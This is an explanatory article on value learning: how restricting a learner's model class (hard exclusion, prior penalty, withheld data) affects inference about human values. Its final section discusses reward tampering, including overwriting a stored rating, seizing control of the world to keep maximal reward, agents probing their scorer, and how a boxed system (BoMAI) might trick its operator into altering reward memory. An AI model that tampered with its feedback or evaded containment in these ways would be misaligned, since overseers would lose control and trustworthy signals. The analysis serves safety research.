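# Restricting the model class of a value-learning system: which failures it removes and which it creates

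## Value learning, model classes and three ways to restrict them

Value learning is an approach to AI design in which a machine infers what people want from evidence about them (their ratings, choices and corrections) and acts accordingly. Such a machine, called a value learner, can reach only conclusions within its model class, or hypothesis space, which is the set of hypotheses it can consider. Engineers usually try to make this class wide so that it can fit more of the world, but some AI safety researchers have argued for narrowing it in chosen places. A learner with no detailed model of its own reward mechanism, of the human mind, or of worlds in which other reasoners are active would be unable to misbehave in certain ways. Whether this makes a value learner safer is contested, and depends a good deal on what the designer leaves out and how.

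### From written goals to learned ones

Interest in learned values grew out of work on "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the document. Because the definition also covers far more advanced systems, Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depends on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He thought such a solution might work very well for a while but would then fail completely. This rule poses a problem for restricting a model class. A machine that is safe because it has no true account of some part of the world seems to rely on a gap in its knowledge.

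*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why trying to make a machine friendly by writing the right goal into it tends to go wrong. Its main example is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognise positive human emotion from faces, voices and body language, then have a much more intelligent system produce as much of that emotion as possible. The more intelligent system would score best by manufacturing a vast number of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. If the designer changes the goal to require real humans, the machine's best plan is to drug them. If drugs are then forbidden, its next option is to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly, because each patch rules out one strategy but leaves the machine maximising the same count.

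Soares took the general reason from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When an objective depends on only some of the variables that describe the world, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about those others. Designers also cannot list the variables in advance. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. On real hardware, the algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines, a possibility that no abstract description of the board would have included.

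He proposes an indirect approach instead. Nobody can write a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, but people can train a recogniser on examples, and perhaps they can do the same for good outcomes.

Yudkowsky separately argued for learning as a way to make a machine accept correction. If a machine is certain of three goals and its programmers want to delete one, then judged by its current goals it should stop them, because otherwise its future self will work towards only two of the three. If the machine instead holds its goals as probabilistic hypotheses about something outside itself, whatever "Friendliness" really refers to, a correction from the programmers is evidence about that target, and the machine has a reason to accept it. Yudkowsky called this arrangement external reference semantics. He warned that unless the designer is very careful, the supposed goals will turn out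 to be mere proxies for whichever signals can adjust them.

Training data alone does not determine what a machine will come to value. *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's later reply to Hibbard, illustrates this with black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 such images, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Any training set that people could assemble is compatible with an enormous number of these sortings, including many that count a molecule-sized smiley face as a smile. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some generalisations over others, selects among them. In a Bayesian learner, this bias comes from the model class and the prior, both of which a designer can change.

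### The Bayesian value learner

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) defines value learners as agents that learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, provided their designers give them an idea of what counts as evidence about it. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is. The agent starts with "a pool of possible utility functions" (Dewey, quoted in the LessWrong wiki entry *value learning*) and a rule that gives each one a probability based on the agent's experience.

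The rule is Bayes' theorem. Write h for a hypothesis and e for the evidence. The prior P(h) is the weight the learner gives h before it sees anything. The likelihood P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if h is true. The posterior, the weight after the evidence, is

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e),

where P(e) is the average of the likelihoods over the whole model class, weighted by the prior.

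In an example from Yudkowsky, a machine assigns a 90% probability to some action X being Friendly. In its model, if X is Friendly, the programmer will say so 80% of the time, mistakenly call it unFriendly 0.01% of the time, and otherwise say nothing. If X is unFriendly, the programmer will say so 90% of the time, mistakenly call it Friendly 1% of the time, and say nothing the remaining 9%. Reading "X is Friendly" raises the probability that X is Friendly from 90% to 99.86%. Reading "X is unFriendly" raises the probability that X is unFriendly from 10% to 99.90%, so one typed sentence can overturn a strong prior. Silence raises the probability that X is Friendly from 90% to 95.24%, because the model assumes the programmer is more likely to comment on an unFriendly action than on a Friendly one.

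In every possible world in this calculation, a programmer's judgement produced the typed words. None includes a colleague leaning on the keyboard or the machine typing the sentence itself, so the machine must assign these events zero probability, however odd the messages become.

A learner's problem is *realizable* if its prior gives the true environment at least some probability. Game theorists say such a prior has a "grain of truth". *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses this assumption for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. Theorists can bound the errors of AIXI's predictions without assuming realizability, but the existing proofs that its actions are optimal all need the assumption. AIXI meets it only by being far larger than the world it has to learn about. A machine that is part of the world cannot do this, since a full description of the world would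 have to include the machine. Researchers are still studying whether a Bayesian agent can be in its own hypothesis class at all, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses the question with specially built classes. Every practical model class is therefore already restricted, and the dispute is about restrictions that designers impose on purpose.

### What a hypothesis has to contain

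The example for what follows is a household assistant, a robot that cooks, cleans and orders groceries. A panel with five keys hangs on the kitchen wall. After each task the householder presses a key from 1 to 5, the panel sends the number over the home network to a log, and the assistant learns what she wants from the log. (The device has a long pedigree: Yudkowsky's 2001 design included a "happy user" button.)

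The assistant makes onion soup, and a 5 appears in the log. To learn anything from that number, the assistant needs a hypothesis with three parts.

One part covers how the world works: what the assistant's actions lead to, for instance whether half an hour of simmering gives a good soup or a burnt one. Another covers how the householder's values produce her behaviour. She may love onions, or dislike them and be polite. The remaining part covers how feedback reaches the machine, that is, whether the number in the log is the one she pressed. If a is the assistant's action, s the resulting state of the kitchen, b the key the householder presses and r the number in the log, then a hypothesis h gives the recorded rating the probability

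P(r | a, h) = the sum, over all s and b, of W(s | a) × H(b | s) × D(r | b, s).

W is the model of the world, H is the model of the person, including her values, and D is the model of the feedback channel, the physical route from her finger to the log.

Papers seldom specify all three together. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the world and the channel with care. A person with utility function u sees state s and emits an "inner reward" equal to u(s), which a distortion built into the state may alter before the machine receives it. Their model of the person is about as simple as possible, since she reports her utility exactly. The machine then learns by elimination. For example, if it receives a reward of 1 for a certain chess position and assumes the reward is undistorted, it rules out every utility function that assigns that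 position a different value. The designer has to supply the class of utility functions and the prior over it, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to do this robustly.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) modelled a human as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her rationality, biases and mistakes. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot determine a person's values, and the assumptions about the planner have to come from somewhere else.

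Most methods assume that people plan fairly well. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for inferring a person's goals from her behaviour, assumes that she acts effectively to get what she wants, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends a softer version of this assumption to many kinds of feedback. It models a person as choosing from a set of options, where the probability of each option rises exponentially with its reward. People violate the assumption systematically. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a test in which three-year-olds choose between a tray of five treats and a tray of two, knowing that they will receive the tray they do *not* point at. They often still point at the tray of five. A learner that assumed they planned well would conclude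 that they prefer fewer treats.

The channel gets the least attention of the three parts. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the reward-rational scheme to ratings, and represents a rating as a course of action paired with a number between two limits. This representation covers what the person chose but not how her choice reached the machine. A designer who adopts it for the kitchen panel has restricted D to the single hypothesis "the log shows the key she pressed", quite possibly without thinking of it as a restriction. Because the probabilities of the three parts multiply, whatever one part can't explain has to be explained by the others. If the network garbles ratings on Tuesdays and D excludes that possibility, the assistant must attribute the low numbers to the cooking or to the householder's tastes.

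*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each agent as having its own value system. It first infers, for each value separately, which options serve that value.

### Physical, causal and intentional models

Proposals to restrict the class often exclude "physical" or "causal" models without distinguishing the two. A *physical model* explains events, including human behaviour, by low-level causes, without mentioning goals or beliefs. Applied to the householder, it would follow nerve signals and muscle movements and predict that a finger will land on key 4. An *intentional model* explains the same movement by what she wants and believes, plus a rule for turning these into action. *Agents and Devices* (2018) shows that a Bayesian learner can decide empirically whether to use an intentional description. Its method averages over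 the goals an agent might have and computes the probability that the observed behaviour is goal-directed.

A *causal model* has implications for what would happen if somebody intervened. It can be as coarse as one likes; "Pressing key 5 puts a 5 in the log" is a causal model even though it leaves out the electronics. A model can also be both causal and intentional, as in "She pressed 2 because she wanted less salt." By contrast, "Ratings run higher on sunny days" may describe only a correlation.

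If a designer excludes every low-level physical model of the panel, the sentence about key 5 remains, and the assistant needs only that sentence to plan on pressing the key itself. To rule out this plan, the designer has to remove the causal link at every level of description. Coarse causal models can stay if the aim is only to rule out detailed modeling, for example a neuron-by-neuron simulation of the householder.

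### Hard exclusion, prior penalty and withheld data

Designers can keep a learner away from a hypothesis in three ways. *Hard exclusion* removes the hypothesis from the model class. A *prior penalty* leaves it in the class with a very low starting weight. *Withheld data* leaves the class and the prior unchanged, but the learner lacks the evidence it needs to form a good model of the subject.

Two models could describe the ratings in the kitchen log. The coarse model predicts the ratings from the quality of the meal. The detailed model also accounts for the panel and the network, which sometimes drop or delay a key press. If each entry the assistant observes has probability 0.9 under the detailed model and 0.6 under the coarse one, every observation multiplies the odds in favour of the detailed model by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

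| Restriction on the detailed model | Odds at the start | After 10 observations | After 35 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 1.5 million to 1 | 638 million to 1 |
| Prior penalty of 2^-20 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 1 to 18,000 | 1.4 to 1 | 608 to 1 |
| Hard exclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withheld data | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The detailed model overcomes a penalty of 2^-20, roughly one in a million, once 1.5^n reaches 2^20, which happens between the 34th and the 35th observation. For a household that rates three meals a day, that takes less than a fortnight. Squaring the penalty to 2^-40 only doubles the wait, to about 69 observations, because evidence compounds. These figures are simplified. If ratings were either good or bad and one in ten went against the detailed model, each contrary rating would divide its odds by four, and it would typically need around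 60 observations to overcome the original penalty. The delay would still be proportional to the penalty's exponent, as long as the detailed model really does predict better.

Hard exclusion gives the detailed model a starting weight of zero. Multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero, so no evidence can restore the model. This permanence makes the method attractive but also dangerous, because the excluded model may be the true one.

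Withholding data, by contrast, leaves the detailed model in the class at full weight. The bottom row of the table assumes that the assistant sees only entries to which both models give the same probability, so the odds stay where the prior put them. A single leaked observation is enough to tip the odds to 3 to 2. In real systems, "the detailed model" is usually a large family of models with many adjustable details, and the protection comes mostly from the learner not knowing which member of the family is right. A learner that has never seen the panel's wiring or the log file has little evidence about this. How long that ignorance lasts depends on what the learner can infer from everything else it sees.

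### What an exclusion has to show

For each proposed exclusion, these distinctions let us ask fairly precisely which failure it makes impossible, which failures it only makes less likely, and what the learner loses.

Hard exclusion rules out hypotheses and the plans that depend on them, but it doesn't prevent accidents. An assistant with no hypothesis in which the panel is an object it can touch cannot plan to press key 5 itself, though it can still knock the panel with its elbow by accident. Planning to press the key is the simplest case of *reward tampering*, which means raising the recorded reward by interfering with the feedback channel instead of doing the task. A prior penalty doesn't make any failure impossible, but it may delay one through a period when people are watching closely. Withholding data is at most as reliable as the secrecy it depends on.

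Restricting the model class can also remove useful abilities. These losses are easy to overlook because the hypotheses that make the assistant dangerous are the same ones that support those abilities. If the assistant cannot represent the panel as an object, it cannot notice that key 4 sticks or tell the householder that her ratings have not been arriving. It also could not allow for her politeness about the onion soup if it had no usable model of her mind.

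## Describing a person as a physical system or as an agent with goals

A physical model and an intentional model can predict the same key press, so a value learner with both in its model class needs a way to choose between them or combine them. The distinction comes from the philosophy of mind. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what something will do. An observer who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical make-up and the forces acting on it. A cook who predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner is using a modest version of this stance. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the thing's materials and assumes that it will work as its designer intended. This is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a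 spring or a battery.

An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs it ought to have, given what it has been exposed to, and which desires it ought to have, then predicts that it will act on those desires in light of those beliefs. An observer can do this with anything, even a lectern. In Dennett's example, one could say the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but the prediction is worthless because the observer already knew it and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, the stance yields predictions that nobody could in practice get any other way. Dennett holds that to have beliefs is just to be reliably predictable in this way.

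Robert Nozick objected that Dennett's account seems to make belief depend on the observer's limitations. Martians who were good enough physicists could predict what Wall Street will do from particles alone. They would not need the intentional stance, so from their point of view people would seem to have no beliefs. Dennett replied with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict every movement of his fingers on the phone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he or someone else could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. In another example, a human observer overhears a woman on the phone telling her husband to bring wine because his boss is coming to dinner. The observer can predict that a car will soon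 stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can reach the same prediction only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away.

A value learner has to find the pattern that the Martians miss. A household assistant with Martian physics could predict that the householder's finger will land on key 2 after a salty soup, and could simulate where it would land after a milder one. But nothing in the calculation would show that the second outcome is better for her.

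Economists similarly distinguish "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour, from "structural" models, which infer the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that only structural models let an economist assess whether a policy would leave people better off. In their example, a structural model of Danish car owners implied that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher petrol tax, would benefit most citizens. Denmark's tax had varied too little for a reduced-form model to predict even how car owners would respond.

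### Agents and devices as rival hypotheses

Orseau, McGill and Legg turned Dennett's distinction into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. Their *device* is a rule that maps the history of inputs directly to probabilities for the next output. Their *agent* has a utility function, and its outputs follow from trying to maximise that function in its environment. Write x for the inputs and y for the outputs. The probability of the observed behaviour under each kind of description is a weighted average:

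M_d(y | x) = the sum, over all devices d, of w_d × d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = the sum, over all utility functions u, of w_u × π_u(y | x)

The weights w are priors, and π_u is the behaviour of an approximately rational agent with utility function u. Such an agent picks a best action most of the time and some other action with probability ε, and the method averages over possible values of ε. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

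P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent class contained four goals, one per balloon. A device could react to the kind of cell in front of it (six possibilities) and to its last move (four), which makes 24 contexts and about 10^14 deterministic rules. They chose paths for the triangle and computed how well each class accounted for them. In the table, a lower number means a better fit, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

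| Path | Misfit of devices | Misfit of agents | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards magenta, then off to green (agents keep one goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path (agents may switch goals) | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
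| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The direct run to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. A clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as goal-directed, because a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. The change of course from magenta to green is the most relevant case for model classes. The triangle's movements are identical in both rows, but the verdict reverses when the agent class gains hypotheses in which an agent can change its mind.

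The verdict also depends on which goals are on the list. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved that for any deterministic behaviour, some combination of goal and beliefs makes that behaviour uniquely optimal. Their construction resembles the lectern, in that the system believes any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. If the list included a goal tailored in this way, the agent description would fit the circling triangle perfectly. A prior against complicated goals would count against such attributions, but McGregor and colleagues had no principled way to rank one attribution above another. They called the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour, including *Agents and Devices*, which McGregor had co-written.

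### Excluding devices and allowing them

Suppose the designer of the household assistant removes every device from the model class, so that the assistant must explain all behaviour by a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg, following Dennett, treat a thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. Without devices, the assistant can use only the second description. Under Bayes' theorem it divides all of its confidence among the hypotheses it has, however badly they fit, so it becomes certain that the kitchen thermostat has a goal. It may then weigh that goal against the householder's wish to open a window. It will also misread the householder when she presses key 4 out of habit on her way past the panel, because it must attribute the press to a goal.

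*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a test that would prevent this. An intentional explanation is justified when it unifies cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different signals, and these cases share no chemical feature that distinguishes them from the rest of its behaviour. An intentional explanation of a simple thermostat fails the test because one switch accounts for everything the thermostat does. But the assistant can apply the test only if it has mechanical explanations to compare.

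Allowing devices creates the opposite problem. When the agent class did not include agents that change their minds, the method classified a path with two goals as having none, and it might do the same to a householder who changed her mind about dinner. More observation can make this worse. In the most general version of *Agents and Devices*, the device class contains every computable rule and gives shorter rules more weight. A learner with this class soon predicts any computable behaviour almost as well as the best rule, with only a fixed amount of extra error at the start. People do not behave like rational agents that occasionally slip at random, so a crude agent model would become less probable relative to the device class with every observation. After enough years, the assistant would be nearly certain that the householder is a device with no wishes for it to serve.

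A class this rich is also hard to divide into devices and agents, because it includes programs that work out what a goal-seeking agent would do and then do it. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of one "interpreter" program, which converts goals into behaviour, to the description. If a designer deleted the explicit agents, the class would still contain all their predictions, with slightly longer descriptions.

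Much of this difficulty comes from treating the two descriptions as competing explanations. McGregor and colleagues regard them as different kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. On that view, the assistant can use physics to predict where a finger will land and an intentional description to decide what to cook. It then has to work out how the person's goals relate to the physical description.

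### Human values in a molecule-level model

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) discusses that relation using the example of a model that simulates every molecule in some group of humans. In one sense the model includes their values, because it contains all the information needed to predict anything those values affect. But a designer who wanted to make the values an AI's target would still have to specify where in the simulation they are. Wentworth argues that this is the hard part, and that better prediction alone does not solve it. Similarly, a molecule-level model of a forest contains everything there is to know about trees but has no component that corresponds to "tree".

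Neural networks often do have such a component. In many networks trained only to predict, a single neuron or a simple direction in the network's internal activity corresponds to "tree". Wentworth's explanation is that a molecule-level simulator can track every molecule in a tree, but a real system lacks the resources to do so and has to summarise. The exact position of each molecule makes no detectable difference to anything far away, because random disturbances in between wash it out. Useful summaries therefore keep the information that does affect distant things. He calls concepts that do this *natural abstractions*, and expects real predictors to use them for the foreseeable future.

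This is an argument for a kind of restriction, but not for a ban. A learner that lacks the resources for the physical model has to describe people in higher-level terms, and wants and beliefs are good candidates. Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. Given such a representation, he thought there was a 10–20% chance that training on human feedback would lead a system to pursue those values. One danger is that the system would instead model the process that collects the feedback.

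His evidence is stronger for trees, which are objects, than for values, which he notes are properties of objects. Values also depend on people's own concepts, which need not match the learner's. A predictor with limited memory might predict people well enough from their habits and social roles alone. Even a compact summary of what a person will do still has to be split into what she wants and how she tries to get it.

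### Why behaviour does not determine a reward

Behaviour alone cannot determine this split. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this even for a learner that is given the environment and the person's whole *policy*, meaning what she would do in every situation. The learner must find a reward function R and a planner p such that p(R) equals her policy π.

Any reward function R can be paired with a planner that produces π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so it outputs π when given R.

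The problem appears even when a person has only two actions to choose from. The householder's cupboard holds onion soup and tomato soup, and she always takes the onion. At least three accounts fit this behavior.

| Account | Reward for onion | Reward for tomato | Planner | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p with R | +1 | -1 | Take the option with the highest reward | Onion |
| -p with -R | -1 | +1 | Take the option with the lowest reward | Onion |
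| Indifferent planner with zero reward | 0 | 0 | Take the onion, whatever the rewards | Onion |

Three accounts fit a woman who picks a tin of onion soup. In the first, she likes onion soup and acts sensibly, with a planner p that turns her reward function R into behavior. In the second, she hates onion soup and reliably picks what she hates, so her reward function is -R and her planner is -p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Both accounts predict the same choice because -p(-R) = p(R). In the third, she wants nothing and her hand goes to the onion tin, which effectively describes her as a device.

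An assistant should serve onion soup if the first account is right and tomato if the second is. If the third is right, it doesn't matter which soup it serves. But all three accounts assign her actual choice a probability of 1, so watching her never changes the odds between them. A bigger menu doesn't help, because the same constructions work for a policy that covers every menu.

### Why simplicity does not help

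A learner can choose between accounts of a person's behavior by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. The learner can then give each pair of planner and reward function a prior weight of 2^-K, so that every extra bit of length halves the weight.

To see why this fails, start with the simplest pair (p, R) that produces her policy. Applying p to R gives π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with a short addition. Another short addition turns π into the planner "ignore the reward and do π", and a reward function of zero takes almost no code. If the additions come to c bits in total, then

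K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

The indifferent account is therefore always within c bits of the simplest possible one. A similar argument covers a "greedy" pair, in which the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward. This account treats every mistake she makes as what she wanted. For the reversed account, putting minus signs on both parts of a pair adds only a few bits, so K(-p, -R) can't exceed K(p, R) by more than c. If c were 10 bits, the prior odds between a pair and its reverse could be at most 1,024 to 1. The choice of programming language could decide which had the higher prior, and evidence would never correct a bad result.

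Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Suppose the householder sometimes takes the tomato tin in poor light because the labels look alike. A sensible pair has to include her taste for onion and some facts about her eyesight, but the greedy pair needs only her policy. Real biases are much harder to describe. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to quantify all of this and settle what counts as a mistake, on which people disagree between cultures and sometimes with themselves. If the conjecture is false, the sensible pair is about as simple as the degenerate ones, and simplicity still doesn't select it.

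The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition. A designer could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest code, but only by knowing the correct pair beforehand. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Another suggestion was to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the simplest degenerate pairs, but a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest can still meet this requirement.

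### What the missing assumption has to do

A learner with no restriction on planners has little basis for choosing an action. If it gives equal weight to the first two accounts of the soup and ignores the third, the expected value of serving onion is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (-1) = 0, and the expected value of serving tomato is also 0. Armstrong and Mindermann drew on an earlier theorem by Everitt and others to make the point more generally. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and the best that was possible. Whatever policy the learner follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

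Excluding physical models would remove only the third account of the soup, in which she is a mechanism. The account in which she loves onions and the one in which she hates them are both intentional models, so they would remain, as would the greedy one. To separate them, the designer has to restrict the planners, for instance by assuming that people don't systematically seek what they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, because it concerns what counts as reasonable behaviour and the learner can't deduce it from observation alone.

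Dennett was less worried about rival interpretations. He cited John McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking, in which a longer coded text makes it less likely that two unrelated decipherings both make sense. But a codebreaker knows roughly what a sensible message looks like, and Dennett's method needs similar assumptions. It starts from perfect rationality and revises downwards, and it attributes the desires that a creature ought to have. Under these assumptions, more behaviour does narrow the possibilities. Where they fail, as in self-deception, he held that there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires a person has.

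Methods that assume near-rational behaviour can work well. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, and that its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Most drivers want to reach their destination, so the assumption is safe for route choice. It is less safe for eating, saving or voting, where a wrong assumption about rationality can lead to a wrong conclusion about values.

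Even assuming the right kind of planner may not be enough to learn what a person wants. Many people discount the future hyperbolically, so they plan to wait for a larger reward but take a smaller one when it is close at hand. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough of such a person's reward function to identify the best policy.

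Data can test part of a restriction. If the designer assumes that people never change goals, the triangle's turn from magenta to green gets a very low probability, and a learner that tracks the accuracy of its predictions can detect this. No behaviour can distinguish p with R from -p with -R, because their predictions never differ. Asking the householder doesn't help, since her answer is one more action that a planner has to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann observed that people often agree in their judgements of one another's irrationality, so they must share some normative assumptions. A learner could discover these by studying how people explain each other, but the designer would still have to decide whether to trust them.

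However, the impossibility result applies only to learning the reward function and the behavioural model together from a single stream of data, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves considered examining the person's internal workings. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only four tens could beat. Bob is betting as if he had them, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that she would lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, anyone who read her code could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

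Evidence of this kind comes from a causal model of the person, possibly a very detailed one, so a designer who excludes such models loses this evidence. *grokking the intentional stance* suggests another drawback of excluding them, since an intentional model that has to predict well in new situations should mirror the causes that actually produce the behaviour. But the variables in a brain are not labelled, so somebody still has to decide which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

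## Excluding models in which feedback is a physical event the system can alter

Although a causal model of the householder's brain might help an assistant learn what she wants, modelling the panel on her wall the same way might help it get high ratings without cooking well. The feedback channel is therefore an obvious place to restrict the model class.

### The tampering argument

The argument begins with a system that chooses the actions it predicts will bring the highest ratings. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a numerical reward, is meant to produce such systems. Some value learners instead treat ratings purely as evidence about what the person wants, which removes the incentive to tamper without removing the system's model of the feedback channel.

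The system also needs a hypothesis about what a rating is. Suppose the kitchen panel stores each rating in a memory cell, which the assistant reads. The assistant's reward is the rating the householder gives in the *given-reward* model, and the number in the cell in the *stored-reward* model.

| Event | Reward in the given-reward model | Reward in the stored-reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Good soup, and she presses 5 | 5 | 5 |
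| Burnt soup, and she presses 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Burnt soup, she presses 2, and the assistant changes the cell to 5 | 2 | 5 |

Until somebody alters the cell, both models give every entry in the log the same probability, so even after ten years of dinners the odds between them are still where the prior put them. The householder can't correct this with a demonstration. If she overwrites the cell herself, the assistant receives the overwritten number, which is evidence for the stored-reward model. She doesn't want the assistant to use that model, but any test that separates the two will support it, because the assistant does receive whatever the cell holds.

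The next premise is that tampering increases reward. Under the stored-reward model, filling the cell with 5s yields more reward than any amount of good cooking, since even an excellent cook gets the occasional 3. The householder would probably reset the cell once she noticed, so an even better plan would prevent that too. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) argue that a system able to take control of the world and neutralise everyone who could interfere could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. They regard this "reward hijacking" as the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser, not a malfunction.

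Finally, the system has to be able to find such a plan. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the reward function is usually a computer program, and that a system may be able to change the program's source code or output. People can easily see how this would raise the reward, and there is no principled reason why an advanced learner could not see it too. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to want to understand how their scorer worked.

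The argument fails if the designer stops the learner from planning with the stored-reward model, even if the learner is very capable and cares only about reward. Because the evidence favors neither model, a restriction on the prior could also last much longer than it would if the excluded model predicted better.

### A sealed room and short episodes

Cohen and colleagues worked out this idea in a theoretical design called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step receives a reward of 0. The next episode starts only when an operator is back inside with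 the door locked.

BoMAI is "myopic" because it chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. Its actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has given all of that episode's rewards, so power over the outside world could not increase them.

This works only if the room is extremely well sealed. In the proposed construction, the operator sits in a glass box inside a concrete box, which is inside a second concrete box, with a near-vacuum between each box and the next. A Faraday cage around the outer box blocks radio signals. The computer is built into the wall of the inner concrete box, where BoMAI cannot persuade the operator to alter it during an episode. He types by blocking laser beams with his body. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the whole installation.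 Cohen and colleagues considered whether the operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos, but dismissed this because a person stops only about one every few years. They thought a nation or a large company could afford to build the room.

BoMAI uses Bayesian inference to learn about this environment. Each of its world-models is a program that predicts observations and rewards from past events and BoMAI's actions. At the start of an episode, BoMAI picks the most probable world-model and follows the plan that this model rates highest. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the prior gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy, the probability of calling on the mentor falls towards zero. BoMAI also eventually collects at least as much reward as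 the mentor would.

But the sealed room does not rule out the stored-reward model. Once the door opens, the operator can no longer change the rewards he gave, but they are still stored in computer memory. BoMAI might trick him into starting a process outside the room that eventually alters the memory cell holding a reward. A BoMAI that planned with the stored-reward model would rate this highly, however well the builders had sealed the room. If nobody has ever altered the memory, BoMAI has no evidence against that model. Cohen and colleagues concluded that a reassuring causal diagram of the real set-up does not guarantee reassuring behaviour. The system's own model must have the same structure.

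### Charging for memory

A designer can't simply find the stored-reward models and delete them, because each world-model is a program that need not contain anything a person would recognise as an operator or a memory cell. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for a measurable property that would tend to separate the harmful programs from the harmless ones, and chose the amount of memory a program uses during an episode.

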